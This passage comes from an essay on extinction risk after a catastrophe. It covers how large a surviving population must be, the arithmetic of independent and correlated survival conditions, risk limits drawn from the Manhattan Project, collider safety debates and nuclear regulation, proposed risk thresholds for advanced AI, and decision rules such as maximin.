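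Calling a population "viable" requires deciding how much risk to accept. A group of 1,300 is viable if a 10% chance of dying out is acceptable. An evaluator who accepts only a 1% chance would require a larger group or more than one group.

These figures also seem to conflict with Rodriguez's turning point of 8,000, which is several times as large as any of them. They differ because her survivors may be split into hundreds of separate groups. She calculates that if 800,000 people were spread evenly across the world in bands of ten, each band would have to search an area about the size of Oxfordshire to find another. With 8,000 survivors, the area would be a hundred times larger, or roughly the size of Great Britain. She leaves out mountains and oceans and assumes that the bands want to meet. After a plague they might avoid each other for years, though she doubts that thousands of groups would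 all do so for a generation.

### Groups that lived or died alone

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich uses two historical expeditions to show how much survival depends on local knowledge. The Franklin expedition, with more than 100 explorers, became stranded in the Arctic and slowly died in a region where the Inuit had hunted for millennia. In Australia, members of the Burke and Wills expedition died among edible plants. One of these, nardoo, slowly depletes the body's vitamin B1 unless the cook knows how to prepare it. Rodriguez, who takes both cases from Henrich, searched a popular survival handbook for the knowledge the explorers had lacked and found almost all of it.

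This suggests that survivors could find the right instructions. It is weaker evidence that they could follow those instructions in time, since spotting a seal's breathing hole takes practice. The two expeditions also consisted of men, so they provide no evidence about whether a community could raise children.

Other small groups founded peoples. Genetic studies that Bradshaw and colleagues cite suggest that the Māori descend from the equivalent of 170 to 230 women, and the first people of the Americas from as few as 70 individuals. These are "effective" population sizes, the number of breeding people that would account for the genetic diversity if everyone mated at random. The actual populations were larger. Bradshaw and colleagues assume a factor of about ten, the average across many species, and get 700 to 4,600 people for these two groups and a third in Siberia.

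The founders of these peoples had advantages that survivors of a catastrophe might lack. They moved into lands with plenty of food and brought the skills of the societies they had left. More importantly, survival bias affects this record too. Groups of settlers who died out left no descendants for geneticists to study, so nobody knows how many attempts failed for each one that succeeded.

There is better evidence that a small number of founders doesn't doom a population genetically. According to Rodriguez, the ten million Ashkenazi Jews alive today descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago. They have higher rates of several inherited diseases, but their numbers grew rapidly. However, those 350 people lived among much larger populations and could trade with them, so their history is weak evidence of whether 350 people could feed and defend themselves alone.

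### The causes of extinction

Another approach starts with the things that might kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review by a Cambridge researcher, collects expert estimates of the risk from each. The firmest figure is for natural dangers such as asteroids and volcanoes. One team used the long survival of humans and their close relatives to put the chance of extinction from these dangers below one in 870,000 per year, or about one in 8,700 per century. ÓhÉigeartaigh passes on a warning that our ancestors didn't depend on today's fragile systems.

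Estimates for dangers that people create vary much more. For engineered pathogens, one pair of researchers calls the chance of extinction extremely low, while the philosopher Toby Ord puts it at 1 in 30 over the next century. In a survey of 2,778 AI researchers, between 38% and 51% put the chance of AI causing extinction or something equally bad at 10% or more, depending on the wording of the question.

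ÓhÉigeartaigh considers extinction "a very high bar", even for several threats together. He still thinks combinations deserve attention, because some of the worst mass extinctions seem to have had more than one cause. The asteroid that struck 66 million years ago hit a world already stressed by enormous volcanic eruptions. Similarly, a world recovering from nuclear war might be unable to divert an asteroid it could otherwise have diverted.

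None of these figures gives the survivors' odds, because each combines the chance of a catastrophe with the chance that it leads to extinction. A 1 in 30 chance of extinction could mean a 1 in 30 chance of a plague that is certain to kill everyone, or a 1 in 3 chance of a plague whose survivors die out one time in ten. The difference matters for a some-survivors strategy, since preparing a community might do a great deal of good in the second case and none in the first.

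ÓhÉigeartaigh also acknowledges that little evidence supports the numbers. The events are extremely rare or have never happened, and when several dangers interact, the possibilities become too complicated to estimate their likelihood with any confidence. No other species is similar enough to humans for its extinction to serve as a guide.

### When every condition has to hold

An evaluator then combines the evidence for the separate conditions to estimate the chance that they all hold. Suppose a community needs twenty conditions to hold for the next fifty years, and each has a 99% chance of doing so. If the conditions are independent, meaning that the failure of one doesn't change the chance that another fails, the chance that all twenty hold is 0.99^20, or about 82%.

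If the conditions aren't independent, the chance that they all hold could be anything from 80% to 99%. In a hundred equally likely futures, each of the twenty conditions would fail in exactly one. All the conditions would hold in 80 futures if the failures happened in twenty different ones, and in 99 if they all happened in the same one.

In a real community, the conditions for survival probably tend to be met or to fail together. A village that has kept its wells clean is also likely to have kept its seed dry and its quarrels under control, while a badly run village may fail at all three. This helps a single community. One failure is enough to kill it, so further failures in the same possible future do no additional harm, and concentrating them there leaves more futures with no failures.

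This is consistent with the danger of chains of failure, such as lost fuel leading to a failed harvest, as long as the 99% for each condition already includes failures that start elsewhere. Suppose a water pump breaks down in 1% of futures and its power supply independently fails in another 1%. The water supply is then only about 98% reliable, and an evaluator who counts only pump failures will wrongly put it at 99%.

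The individual estimates can matter even more than the dependence between them. Assuming independence, lowering the chance of each of the twenty conditions from 99% to 95% reduces the chance that all of them hold from 82% to about 36%. Few people could tell a 95% chance from a 99% chance for something like trust between strangers after a disaster.

Another weakness of multiplying guesses is that the result can depend on how the risks are divided up. In *Universal Doomsday*, Gerig, Olum and Vilenkin (2013) use the same multiplication for civilisations that face several independent threats. In one version of their model, every survival rate from 0% to 100% is equally likely for each threat, so the average is one half. Five threats then leave a civilisation with a 1 in 32 chance of surviving, before they take any other evidence into account. But counting nuclear war and biological war as two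 threats, instead of counting war as one, would halve that chance without any new evidence. The same can happen with a list of survival conditions, unless the probability of each one comes from evidence about that condition.

### When one community is enough

A species needs only one of its communities to last, so its chance of lasting can be much higher than any single community's. If five communities each have a 60% chance of lasting, and their chances are independent, the chance that all five fail is 0.4^5, or about 1%.

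If there is also a 5% chance of an event that would kill all five communities, such as an epidemic that travellers carry between them, the chance of losing everyone rises from 1% to about 6%. The total exceeds 5% because the communities may still all fail separately if the shared event doesn't happen. Doubling the number of communities to ten reduces the chance that they all fail separately from 1% to about 1 in 10,000, but the total chance of extinction remains just over 5%. Dependence concentrates failures in the same futures, which helps a single community but hurts a set of them, because it makes futures in which every community fails more likely.

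Some communities may also survive or die together. *Indefinite survival through backup copies* (Sandberg and Armstrong, 2012) gives a formula for cases where a fraction of the copies always share the same fate. If five of ten communities are in the same valley and a flood there kills all five or none, those five count as one, so the ten protect the species only as well as six independent communities would. With the same 60% chance of survival for each, the chance of losing everyone rises from about 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 240.

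Rodriguez supports her conclusions with similar calculations. If 800,000 survivors form 800 groups of 1,000, and each group has a 99% chance of dying out, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. If they instead form 80 groups of 10,000, each with the same 99% chance, the chance that all of them die out is 45%. She thinks 99% is too pessimistic for groups that large and that 90% is the most anyone should assume, which lowers the chance to about 1 in 5,000.

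Rodriguez assumes that the groups are independent and acknowledges that any connection between their fates would make the true risk higher. She defends the assumption in a footnote, saying that survivors would spread out to avoid competing for food and would have little transport that could spread problems between groups. She adds that groups would differ in their skills, cooperation and immunity to disease. But she accepts that a nuclear winter would affect every group to some extent, and she worries that survivors might all end up in one habitable region, where a single disaster could reach them. If there is a 5% chance of an event that kills all 800 groups, the risk rises from 1 in 3,000 to slightly more than 5%, about 150 times higher.

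The calculations have a second problem when the groups are very small. Rodriguez says that even if each of 80,000 bands of ten had a 99% chance of dying out, it would be virtually certain that some band survived. That is correct, but in Moore's simulation every group of this size died out when fertility was low, so the true chance may be higher than 99%. If each band had only a 1 in 100,000 chance of lasting, the chance of losing all 80,000 would be about 45%. The bands would have the best chance of lasting if they joined up, as Rodriguez expects them to.

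Communities that help each other can also become more likely to fail together. Rodriguez describes an experiment by Elga in which volunteers ran imaginary power companies, each supplying ten cities, and chose their own safety margins. Companies that could move spare power between cities were 35 times more likely to fail in all ten at once. Villages that share grain can help one another through a local drought, but if they count on this and store less, a drought that covers the whole region may starve them all.

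### Risk over many centuries

These probabilities all cover limited periods, and Rodriguez's covers a single generation. If a community survives that long and then faces a 1% risk of dying out each century, it has about a 37% chance of lasting another 100 centuries. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008) studies what anything, from a computer file to a species, would need to last forever. If the risk of being lost stays constant, however small it is, the chance of lasting forever is zero. The chance is above zero only if the risk keeps falling, and falls fast enough.

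He gives a simple way to calculate how much difference this makes. Suppose the risk is 1% in the first century and falls to about 60% of its previous value each century after that. The total risk over all future time is then equivalent to only 2.5 centuries at 1%, so the chance of lasting forever is about 97.5%. If the risk instead falls by a hundredth of its value each century, the total is equivalent to 100 centuries at 1%, and the chance of lasting forever is 37%.

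If the risk falls more slowly, extinction may still be certain eventually. This is the case if the risk is 1% in the first century, half of that in the second, a third of the original risk in the third, and so on. But the community still has about a 95% chance of lasting 100 centuries, which most people would consider a success.

Continuing to add communities can reduce the risk. In Eubanks's example, someone starts with one copy of a valuable file, adds another each year, and replaces any copy that is lost. If each copy has a 50% chance of lasting the year, the file has a 29% chance of surviving forever. Most of the danger comes at the start, when there are few copies, so starting with ten would raise the chance to about 99.8%. Sandberg and Armstrong show that the number of copies can grow even more slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of time. For copies this fragile, one sufficient rate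 would give about 11 copies after 100 years and about 23 after 10,000.

These results depend on two assumptions that suit files better than villages. The first is that somebody quickly replaces every lost copy. Copying a file takes seconds, but replacing a dead village means finding willing settlers and waiting decades for them to raise children. The second is that copies are lost independently. Both papers show that a constant risk of losing every copy at once, however small, rules out lasting forever. If there is a 1% risk each century that all villages die out together, a thousand villages have no better than a 37% chance of lasting 100 centuries, the same as a single village that faced only that risk.

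Distance alone may not make communities independent. Eubanks illustrates this with a game in which it is safe to act on every odd-numbered turn until turn 999, when acting is fatal. A population that always acts on odd-numbered turns dies on that turn. A varied population loses many of its members, but those that happened not to act survive and multiply. Similarly, five distant valleys that all grow the same variety of wheat could all lose their crops to one new disease. A single community cannot rely on differences between communities, so it has to foresee each danger, which Eubanks thinks is possible but less robust.

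Even if the survivors' risk falls for centuries, it could rise again. If they recover far enough to rebuild the technology that caused the catastrophe, their descendants will face the same danger.

### Would a tiny group in a bunker be enough?

Some people think this arithmetic makes survival look harder than it is. In the most extreme version of their argument, the species needs only one woman in a bunker, with plenty of food and a large store of frozen sperm. A disease that infected only humans would disappear once it ran out of people to infect, and a nuclear winter would eventually end. She could then come out and start again.

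This isn't impossible. The frozen sperm would make up for the missing men and prevent most of the inbreeding, and every group in Moore's simulation has some chance of lasting. But a single accident or difficult birth could end the attempt. If she raised four children, the chance that none was a girl would be 1 in 16. The sperm would also have to stay frozen, possibly for decades, until her daughters and granddaughters could use it.

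A group of ten would be safer, but it would stay small for a long time. At the growth rate in Bradshaw and colleagues' model, ten people would need about 1,300 years to become 1,300. Even at 3% a year, which is very fast, they would need about 160 years.

The argument is more convincing with many bunkers. If a thousand of them each had a 1% chance of restarting the species, and their fates were independent, the chance that all of them failed would be about 1 in 23,000. Building them in different countries would keep a local accident from destroying them all, but the survivors would still emerge into the same world. If the disease lived on in animals, everyone leaving a bunker would be exposed to it. They could wear protective suits and disinfect their food, but only until they ran out of suits and disinfectant.

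An enemy could also hunt down the survivors. One commenter on Rodriguez's study expects the risk of extinction from war to come mainly from future arsenals, with millions of nuclear weapons, many kinds of biological weapon, and billions of robotic drones that kill survivors even in bunkers. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the catastrophe leaves behind drones like these, or keeps the outside world deadly for longer than anyone's supplies last. The chance that the survivors die out is then at least 2%, however many bunkers there are.

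## Setting a limit on the risk of extinction

A risk limit is the highest probability of a stated harm that an evaluator will accept over a stated period. A 2% chance that the survivors die out is too high only if it exceeds that limit. The sceptics' argument therefore works only if the limit for extinction is very low. People have proposed limits from about three in a thousand down to less than one in a million billion, differing mainly in what they compare extinction with.

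### What a limit has to specify

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines a risk limit by the likelihood and severity of a harm. In US aviation, for instance, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight-hour. The UK's nuclear regulator considers the risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

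Both limits include a unit of time, and a limit on extinction needs one too, because small yearly risks add up.

Whoever sets the limit must also decide whether it covers each act separately or all acts together. A government that allows each project a one-in-a-million risk and approves a thousand projects has accepted a total risk of about one in a thousand. A limit on the total would prevent this, but somebody would have to divide the allowed risk among projects, including those in other countries.

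An evaluator also has to define the harm being limited. A limit on the risk of extinction alone doesn't rule out mass death, so the evaluator may want to limit deaths too.

### Three in a million

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller asked a small group of colleagues in Berkeley whether an atomic bomb might ignite the air. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse and release energy, which might heat the surrounding nitrogen enough to keep the reaction going. Robert Oppenheimer took the question to his superior, Arthur Compton. In an interview published in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Hans Bethe recalled doing the first calculation and finding ignition "incredibly unlikely".

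Emil Konopinski, Teller and a colleague later studied the problem in more detail. They compared the energy that reactions in heated air would release with the energy that the air would lose as radiation, and assumed the worst wherever they lacked data. They found that the air would always lose more energy than the reactions released.

The famous number comes from a 1959 magazine feature by the novelist Pearl Buck, who wrote it after talking to Compton. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces the passage. According to Buck, Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth had been more than about three in a million, but the calculated chance was slightly lower.

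Bethe rejected this account in the 1970s, writing that Buck had misunderstood Compton and that ignition was impossible, so probabilities were irrelevant. His earlier testimony to a Senate committee was less absolute. Time magazine quoted him as calling ignition "extremely unlikely".

In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Adrian Kent writes that Compton probably did give the figure, since he apparently never corrected it. But Kent can't see how anyone could have calculated it, because Konopinski's report contains no probability of disaster. Bethe told Kent through an intermediary that Compton had probably made the number up, and that it was far too large.

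The figure is therefore useless as an estimate of the danger. If Compton did say it, it still shows roughly how much risk one decision-maker thought acceptable during a war. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million corresponds to about 7,000 expected deaths. Buck also quotes Compton as saying it would be better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to risk ending humanity. Taken literally, that would rule out even a risk of three in a million.

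### The collider at Brookhaven

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States, smashes gold nuclei together. Before it started in 2000, some people feared that it might create a black hole, make empty space collapse into a different state, or produce a "strangelet", a hypothetical lump of matter. If a strangelet had a negative charge, it might convert the matter around it into more of itself until it had converted the whole Earth.

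In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues found all three dangers incompatible with well-established physics. A strangelet disaster would require four conditions, each unlikely: large amounts of strange matter are stable, tiny lumps of it last long enough to matter, a collider can make such a lump, and the lump has a negative charge.

The review also compared RHIC with natural collisions. Fast iron nuclei from space have struck iron on the Moon's surface about 10^28 times without destroying the Moon, while RHIC's planned ten-year run would involve about 2 × 10^11 collisions. A second safety paper, *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, by Dar, De Rujula and Heinz, based a similar argument on exploding stars. Strangelets that formed in space would end up inside new stars and make them explode, so the number of exploding stars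 limits how often strangelets can form. This bounded the risk at two in 100 million over RHIC's ten years.

Both bounds depend on assumptions about strangelets, which nobody has seen. If only gold collisions at RHIC's energies can make them, and they form at rest, the Moon's survival proves little. If they decay before reaching a star but last long enough to do damage on Earth, the bound from exploding stars no longer holds. Kent (2000) examined loopholes like these in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, but made clear that they do not affect the theoretical case for safety, on which Jaffe and colleagues mainly relied. Jaffe and colleagues pointed out that no bound holds if critics may assume arbitrarily bad physics.

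The reviewers were less careful about what counted as a small risk. In their first version, they wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, they withdrew the remark, lowered the bound to about 1 in 100,000 on the same pessimistic assumptions, and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. Dar and his colleagues claimed that their bound made it safe to run RHIC for 500 million years, which is 50 million ten-year runs. If each run carried the maximum risk under their bound, two in 100 million, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%.

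Kent stresses that a bound is not an estimate, and that the true risk may well be zero. But if a bound is the only reassurance available, he thinks people should ask whether they would go ahead if the risk were that high. With six billion people alive, a two in 100 million risk of extinction corresponds to 120 expected deaths. He doubts that any government would have approved RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people.

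Nobody had set a limit in advance, which was part of the trouble. Johnson (2016) notes in *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* that US agencies often act against private companies over a one-in-a-million chance of killing a single person, while the law lets agencies decide for themselves what risks their own experiments may impose. He wants courts to review such decisions. Kent wants the limit to be agreed beforehand and experts with no stake in the experiment to take part in the debate.

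### From five deaths to six billion

Kent derives his own limit from British rules on solid nuclear waste disposal. These rules require operators to keep reducing the risk of serious harm to health until it is below one in a million per year. The figure applies to the "critical group", the people whose habits or location put them most at risk. This group usually has between a few and a few hundred members, and Kent assumes that a typical accident would kill about five people.

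At the limit, the expected number of deaths is 10^-6 × 5, or five in a million per year. For an event that kills six billion people to have the same expected toll, its probability must be:

5 × 10^-6 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 8 × 10^-16 per year

Kent rounds this to 10^-15, or one in a million billion. With today's eight billion people, it would be about 6 × 10^-16.

He then argues that the acceptable risk must be well below even this figure, for two reasons. First, people who dislike risk regard a gamble as at least as bad as getting its average result for certain. Second, a disaster that kills N people is at least N times as bad as one that kills a single person. A 10^-15 chance of killing everyone is therefore at least as bad as a one-in-a-million chance of killing five, and probably worse.

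How much this lowers the limit depends on how quickly disasters get worse as the number of deaths rises, which Kent doesn't specify. If the badness of N deaths rises as N^1.1, the limit falls by a further factor of (1.2 × 10^9)^0.1, or about eight, because six billion is 1.2 billion times five. If it rises as N^1.5, the limit falls by a factor of about 35,000. Kent also gives a limit of 10^-22 for those who count the loss of future generations, which raises the separate question of how much worse extinction is than mass death.

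Not everyone shares this aversion to large disasters. Someone might prefer a two-in-100-million chance of killing everybody to the certain deaths of 120 people, because the gamble will almost certainly kill nobody. Kent can reply that governments and insurers usually treat a loss that is twice as large as more than twice as bad. But his principle is a value judgment, and someone can reject it without miscalculating the risk.

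Scaling from five deaths to six billion makes a much larger difference. Kent reads the waste rule as a limit on events that kill about five people. Someone else could read it as protection for each individual, so that nobody near a waste site faces a risk above one in a million per year. The limit on the risk of killing everyone would then also be one in a million per year, a billion times looser than Kent's, because the number of people at risk wouldn't matter.

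That reading is also awkward, because a one-in-a-million annual risk across eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths a year. Regulators can presumably tolerate that risk near a waste site partly because so few people live there.

The choice of starting rule matters less, because scaling almost any modern safety rule by expected deaths gives a tiny number. The US agencies' one-in-a-million chance of a single death gives about 10^-16. The aviation limit, for a plane that carries 150 people and flies continuously for a year, gives about 10^-13.

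### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even an extremely low limit is useful only if someone can tell whether a project meets it. A safety report gives the probability of disaster on the assumption that its own argument is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, add the possibility that it isn't:

P(disaster) = P(disaster, if the argument is sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster, if it is flawed) × P(flawed)

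Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that the report's argument is flawed, and that if it is, the risk is 1%. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes just under one in a million to the total risk, and the possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.01, or ten in a million. The total is about eleven in a million, most of it from the possibility of a mistake. If the report had put the risk at one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

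A one-in-a-thousand chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. In hospitals, about 1% to 2% of drug doses are wrong, even though such mistakes can kill. An argument can also fail because its model leaves something out. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons but got 15, because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium.

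The case for RHIC's safety also had a flaw. The collider had been running for five years when Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that survival bias weakens the evidence from the Earth and Moon. Their corrected bound on the risk was still below 10^-12 per year. Since finding this flaw did not reveal a danger, the risk when a safety argument is flawed may be far below 1%. Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how large that risk is, but argue that a developer who relies on a low value should have to justify it.

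A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first. If each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million, and the added risk in the example above falls from ten in a million to one in 100 million. A later study of CERN's Large Hadron Collider combined three arguments in this way. Tiny black holes should evaporate. If they don't, they should at least keep their electric charge, in which case those made by cosmic rays would already have caused any harm. If they do lose their charge, the great age of some very dense stars shows that the black holes can't grow fast enough to threaten the Earth.

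It is harder to find independent arguments that a village would survive a catastrophe, because most will rely on the same guesses about the climate and how frightened people behave. If there is a 10% chance that the argument for the village's survival is flawed, and a 10% chance that the village dies out if it is, the risk of the village dying out is at least 1%, even if the official estimate is lower.

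### Limits for advanced AI

In many industries, a company estimates the risk of a project and adds safety measures until the estimate is within a fixed limit. The method works only if the estimates are honest and somebody listens to the people who make them. Price (2023) recalls in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers were aiming for a 1 in 100,000 risk of losing a space shuttle, while engineers at the agency put the real risk at about 1 in 100.

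Price thinks AI should be much safer than that, since the worst outcome is so much worse. He suggests the accident rate of commercial aviation, about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a "very crude upper bound" on an acceptable risk to the species. He doesn't say what would correspond to a flight. It could be the release of one AI system, a year of using it, or the whole development of the technology, and the total risk would be very different in each case.

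Another kind of limit is the capability threshold, which *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes as the most common approach in advanced AI. It is a level of ability, such as being able to help a novice make a biological weapon, at which a developer has to add safeguards. Developers can test for an ability more easily than they can estimate a probability of disaster, but the test doesn't show how much risk remains.

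Koessler and colleagues recommend that a developer or regulator first choose a risk limit, then trace the steps by which an AI system could cause the harm, and use this to work out which abilities would push the risk over the limit. Tests for those abilities would then guide most decisions. They don't want the limit to determine decisions by itself, because estimates of AI risk are still unreliable and a strict limit would reward developers for producing low ones. They regard governments as the most legitimate bodies to set the limit.

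Many developers also judge a system by its "marginal risk", meaning how much it changes the risk compared with some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* warns that developers use different baselines, which can shift as technology advances, so the total danger may grow without anybody noticing. For example, if each of twenty new systems adds a tenth of a percentage point to the risk of extinction compared with the one before, each increase looks small, but together they add two percentage points.

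Some economists would accept a much higher risk than Price or Kent. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) weighs the risk of extinction against economic growth. In one of its scenarios, going ahead with transformative AI is worthwhile only if the one-off chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. With eight billion people alive, that corresponds to about 22 million expected deaths. The figure is a break-even point, so it is closer to the most risk the benefits could justify than to a safety standard. The results vary considerably between scenarios. If AI brings a continuing risk that rises as people get richer, no level of growth makes it worthwhile.

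Leading figures in AI give odds of catastrophe that are higher than any of these limits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) quotes Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, as giving a 10% to 25% chance of something going catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Such a catastrophe might leave survivors, so his figure isn't an estimate of the risk of extinction. But if even one in a hundred of these catastrophes killed everyone, the risk of extinction would be at least one in a thousand, which is 10,000 times Price's upper bound.

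### Can anyone verify such a small risk?

One objection to tiny limits is that nobody can tell whether a project meets them. A physicist who worked on the safety of the Large Hadron Collider spoke of a risk below 10^-40. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) argues that such numbers mean little when the calculation's chance of being wrong is so much larger than the risk it gives.

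Engineers already face a mild form of this problem. They can't fly a new aircraft for a billion hours, about 114,000 years, to check that it meets the aviation limit, but they can test the parts, study how these might fail together, and learn from aircraft already in service. Sound reasoning can also support small probabilities when the mechanism is well understood. Ord and colleagues mention lotteries, whose organisers regularly rely on odds below one in a million.

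We rarely have such good evidence about catastrophic technologies. If a project carries a 1% risk whenever its safety argument is flawed, a developer can show that it meets Kent's limit only if the chance of a flaw is below one in 10^13. That would take five fully independent arguments, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed. In practice, meeting the 10^-15 limit is more a matter of showing that no plausible route to disaster exists than of measuring the risk.

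An evaluator who can't confirm that a risk is below 10^-15 may still have good reason to think that it is above one in a thousand. The second judgement is more relevant to most some-survivors strategies, because they already assume a serious chance of catastrophe.

### Would a tiny limit forbid nearly everything?

If no argument is perfect, nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no plausible way for a pencil to do this, so not dropping it seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two possibilities cancel out. Price adds that the worry about absurdly small probabilities doesn't apply to AI, because experts' estimates of the risk are far from tiny.

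Kent replies that people should try to apply strict limits before giving up on them. More theoretical work, and perhaps a cautious series of preliminary experiments, could probably have tightened the bounds for RHIC considerably. He accepts that some interesting experiments might have to wait or never happen. If a strict policy proved impossible to apply consistently, he would want people to reconsider it.

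These replies work for pencils and probably for colliders. They are less convincing for decisions that have real effects, in either direction, on a known danger. Signing an arms treaty might change the chance of nuclear war by far more than 10^-15, and so might refusing to sign it. A limit that rules out both options does not help a government choose between them, so the government would also need a decision rule for cases in which every option exceeds the limit.

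### The risk of not acting

A limit on new risks may also ignore the dangers that a technology would remove. Compton believed that the alternative to the bomb might be a Nazi victory. A collider might lead to a discovery that saves many lives. Kent grants that even a small chance of such a benefit could outweigh a risk of 10^-15. He replies that RHIC's defenders had called the risk negligible, and benefits can't make a risk negligible even if they make it worth taking.

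The natural risk of extinction gives some idea of how much people could gain from a technology that protects them from nature. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, use how long humans have survived to estimate an upper limit on this risk. If the yearly risk had been 1 in 14,000, the chance of surviving 200,000 years would have been about one in a million, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A yearly risk of 1 in 87,000 would have given a 10% chance of surviving that long. The same 10% standard, applied to the two-million-year history of the genus *Homo*, gives the bound of 1 in 870,000 that ÓhÉigeartaigh reports.

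Survival bias weakens this evidence less than one might expect. People who evolved under a high risk of extinction could have survived by luck until they developed science, but they would usually have developed it early, so their history would be short. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested, the bias changed the bounds by less than a factor of two. It matters much more if science can't develop without a long, fixed period of evolution, which the researchers consider implausible.

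Some people involved in collider policy have judged artificial risks by comparing them with natural ones. Under the "asteroid test", an artificial risk of extinction is acceptable if it is below the risk from asteroids, which Kent puts at about one in a billion per year. He objects that an industry that killed 10,000 unwilling people a year couldn't excuse itself by pointing out that far more die of natural causes. Asteroids are also a poor standard because people may learn to deflect them.

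Natural risk is more useful for checking claims about what a technology would prevent. Suppose a technology carries a one-off 1% risk of extinction but would then protect humanity from every natural danger. Even if natural risk is as high as 1 in 870,000 per year, the technology would need about 8,700 years to make up for the risk of introducing it. Its defenders would do better to argue that it prevents a larger human-made danger. That may be true, but they would need separate evidence, because human history provides no comparable limit on the risk from such dangers.

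### What the limits demand of survivors

For a given chance of catastrophe, a limit on the total risk of extinction determines how reliable the surviving community has to be. The table assumes a 10% chance of catastrophe and treats each figure as a limit on the whole strategy, although Kent's limit is yearly and Price doesn't specify a period.

| Limit on extinction | Basis | Highest acceptable chance that the survivors die out |
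|---|---|---|
| 0.28% | Break-even point in *The Economics of p(doom)* | 2.8% |
| 3 in a million | Figure attributed to Compton | 3 in 100,000 |
| 1 in 10 million | Price's crude upper bound | 1 in a million |
| 10^-15 | Kent's scaling of the waste rule | 10^-14 |

If the town on Mars has a 5% chance of dying out after the disaster, the total risk is 0.5%, which fails all four tests. Many scattered communities might do better. Rodriguez's 800 independent groups had about a 1 in 3,000 chance of all dying out, which would bring the total risk to about 1 in 30,000. That passes the economists' test but fails the other three. If there were also a 5% chance of an event that kills every group, the scattered communities would fail the economists' test too.

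Lowering the chance of catastrophe can reduce the risk of extinction much more. With the same 5% chance of dying out, the Martian town would meet Price's limit if the chance of catastrophe were below two in a million. But the town reduces the risk of extinction only by a factor of twenty, so the technology would have to be extremely safe even without the town.

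## Choosing a decision rule

A government whose options all exceed its limit on extinction risk still needs a decision rule. Suppose it is choosing for a world of eight billion people and has three options for handling a new technology.

| Option | What happens | Chance of extinction | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: save some | 99% of people die for certain; a plan is meant to keep the other 80 million alive | 0.5%, though supporters say zero | About 7.92 billion |
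| B: gamble | Everyone lives and enjoys the technology's benefits, unless it kills everyone | 2% | 160 million |
| C: hold back | Everyone goes without the technology, but other dangers remain | 0.1% | 8 million |

Option A is a some-survivors strategy with a flawed guarantee. A 1% limit on extinction risk would rule out only B, a 0.2% limit would rule out A and B, and a one-in-a-million limit would rule out all three options.

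A rule that minimises expected deaths selects C and ranks A far below it. The flaw in A's guarantee hardly affects this result, because it adds only 400,000 expected deaths (0.5% of 80 million) to the 7.92 billion that are certain. Anyone who thinks extinction is much worse than the deaths of the last 80 million people will want a rule that accounts for that difference.

### The best worst case

Maximin selects the option with the best worst case. If the government believes the guarantee, A's worst case is that 80 million people survive, while the worst case under either B or C is that nobody does. Maximin therefore selects A, and would do so even if B and C each had only a one-in-a-trillion chance of causing extinction, because it ignores probabilities.

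If the government doubts the guarantee, all three options have the same worst case, so maximin ranks them equally. Even a one-in-a-billion chance that the 80 million die would remove A's advantage. The government could break the tie by comparing the second-worst outcomes, but this would favour B, whose second-worst outcome is that everyone lives and has the technology, even though B is twenty times more likely than C to end in extinction.

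The case for maximin is that people who survive can try again. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* describes a tradition in decision theory that treats the maxim "Live to fight another day" as a principle of rational choice. The principle is most attractive when nobody can say how likely the outcomes are. Buchak (2019), in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*, replies that maximin ignores all differences, even serious ones, between outcomes other than the worst. Under A, for instance, it gives no weight to the 7.92 billion people who die.

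The philosopher Stephen Gardiner accepts maximin only under conditions he adapts from John Rawls. People must lack reliable probabilities, care little about gains above the minimum they can secure, and face unacceptable outcomes under the other options. Gardiner adds that the threats must be realistic. Option A fails the condition about gains, since people care a great deal whether 80 million or eight billion survive. Option C fits better, provided people can live well without the technology and the government treats the remaining 0.1% risk as too small to count.

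Somebody therefore has to decide which risks are too small to count. Buchak points out that maximin needs such a threshold in practice, and the threshold can determine the verdict:

- If the government ignores every risk below 3%, maximin selects B, since its worst case is now that everyone lives with the technology.
- If it ignores only risks below 1%, maximin selects C.
- If it ignores only risks below 0.05%, all three options tie again.

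Option A doesn't win at any of these thresholds. It would beat B at the 1% threshold, but only if holding back were impossible.

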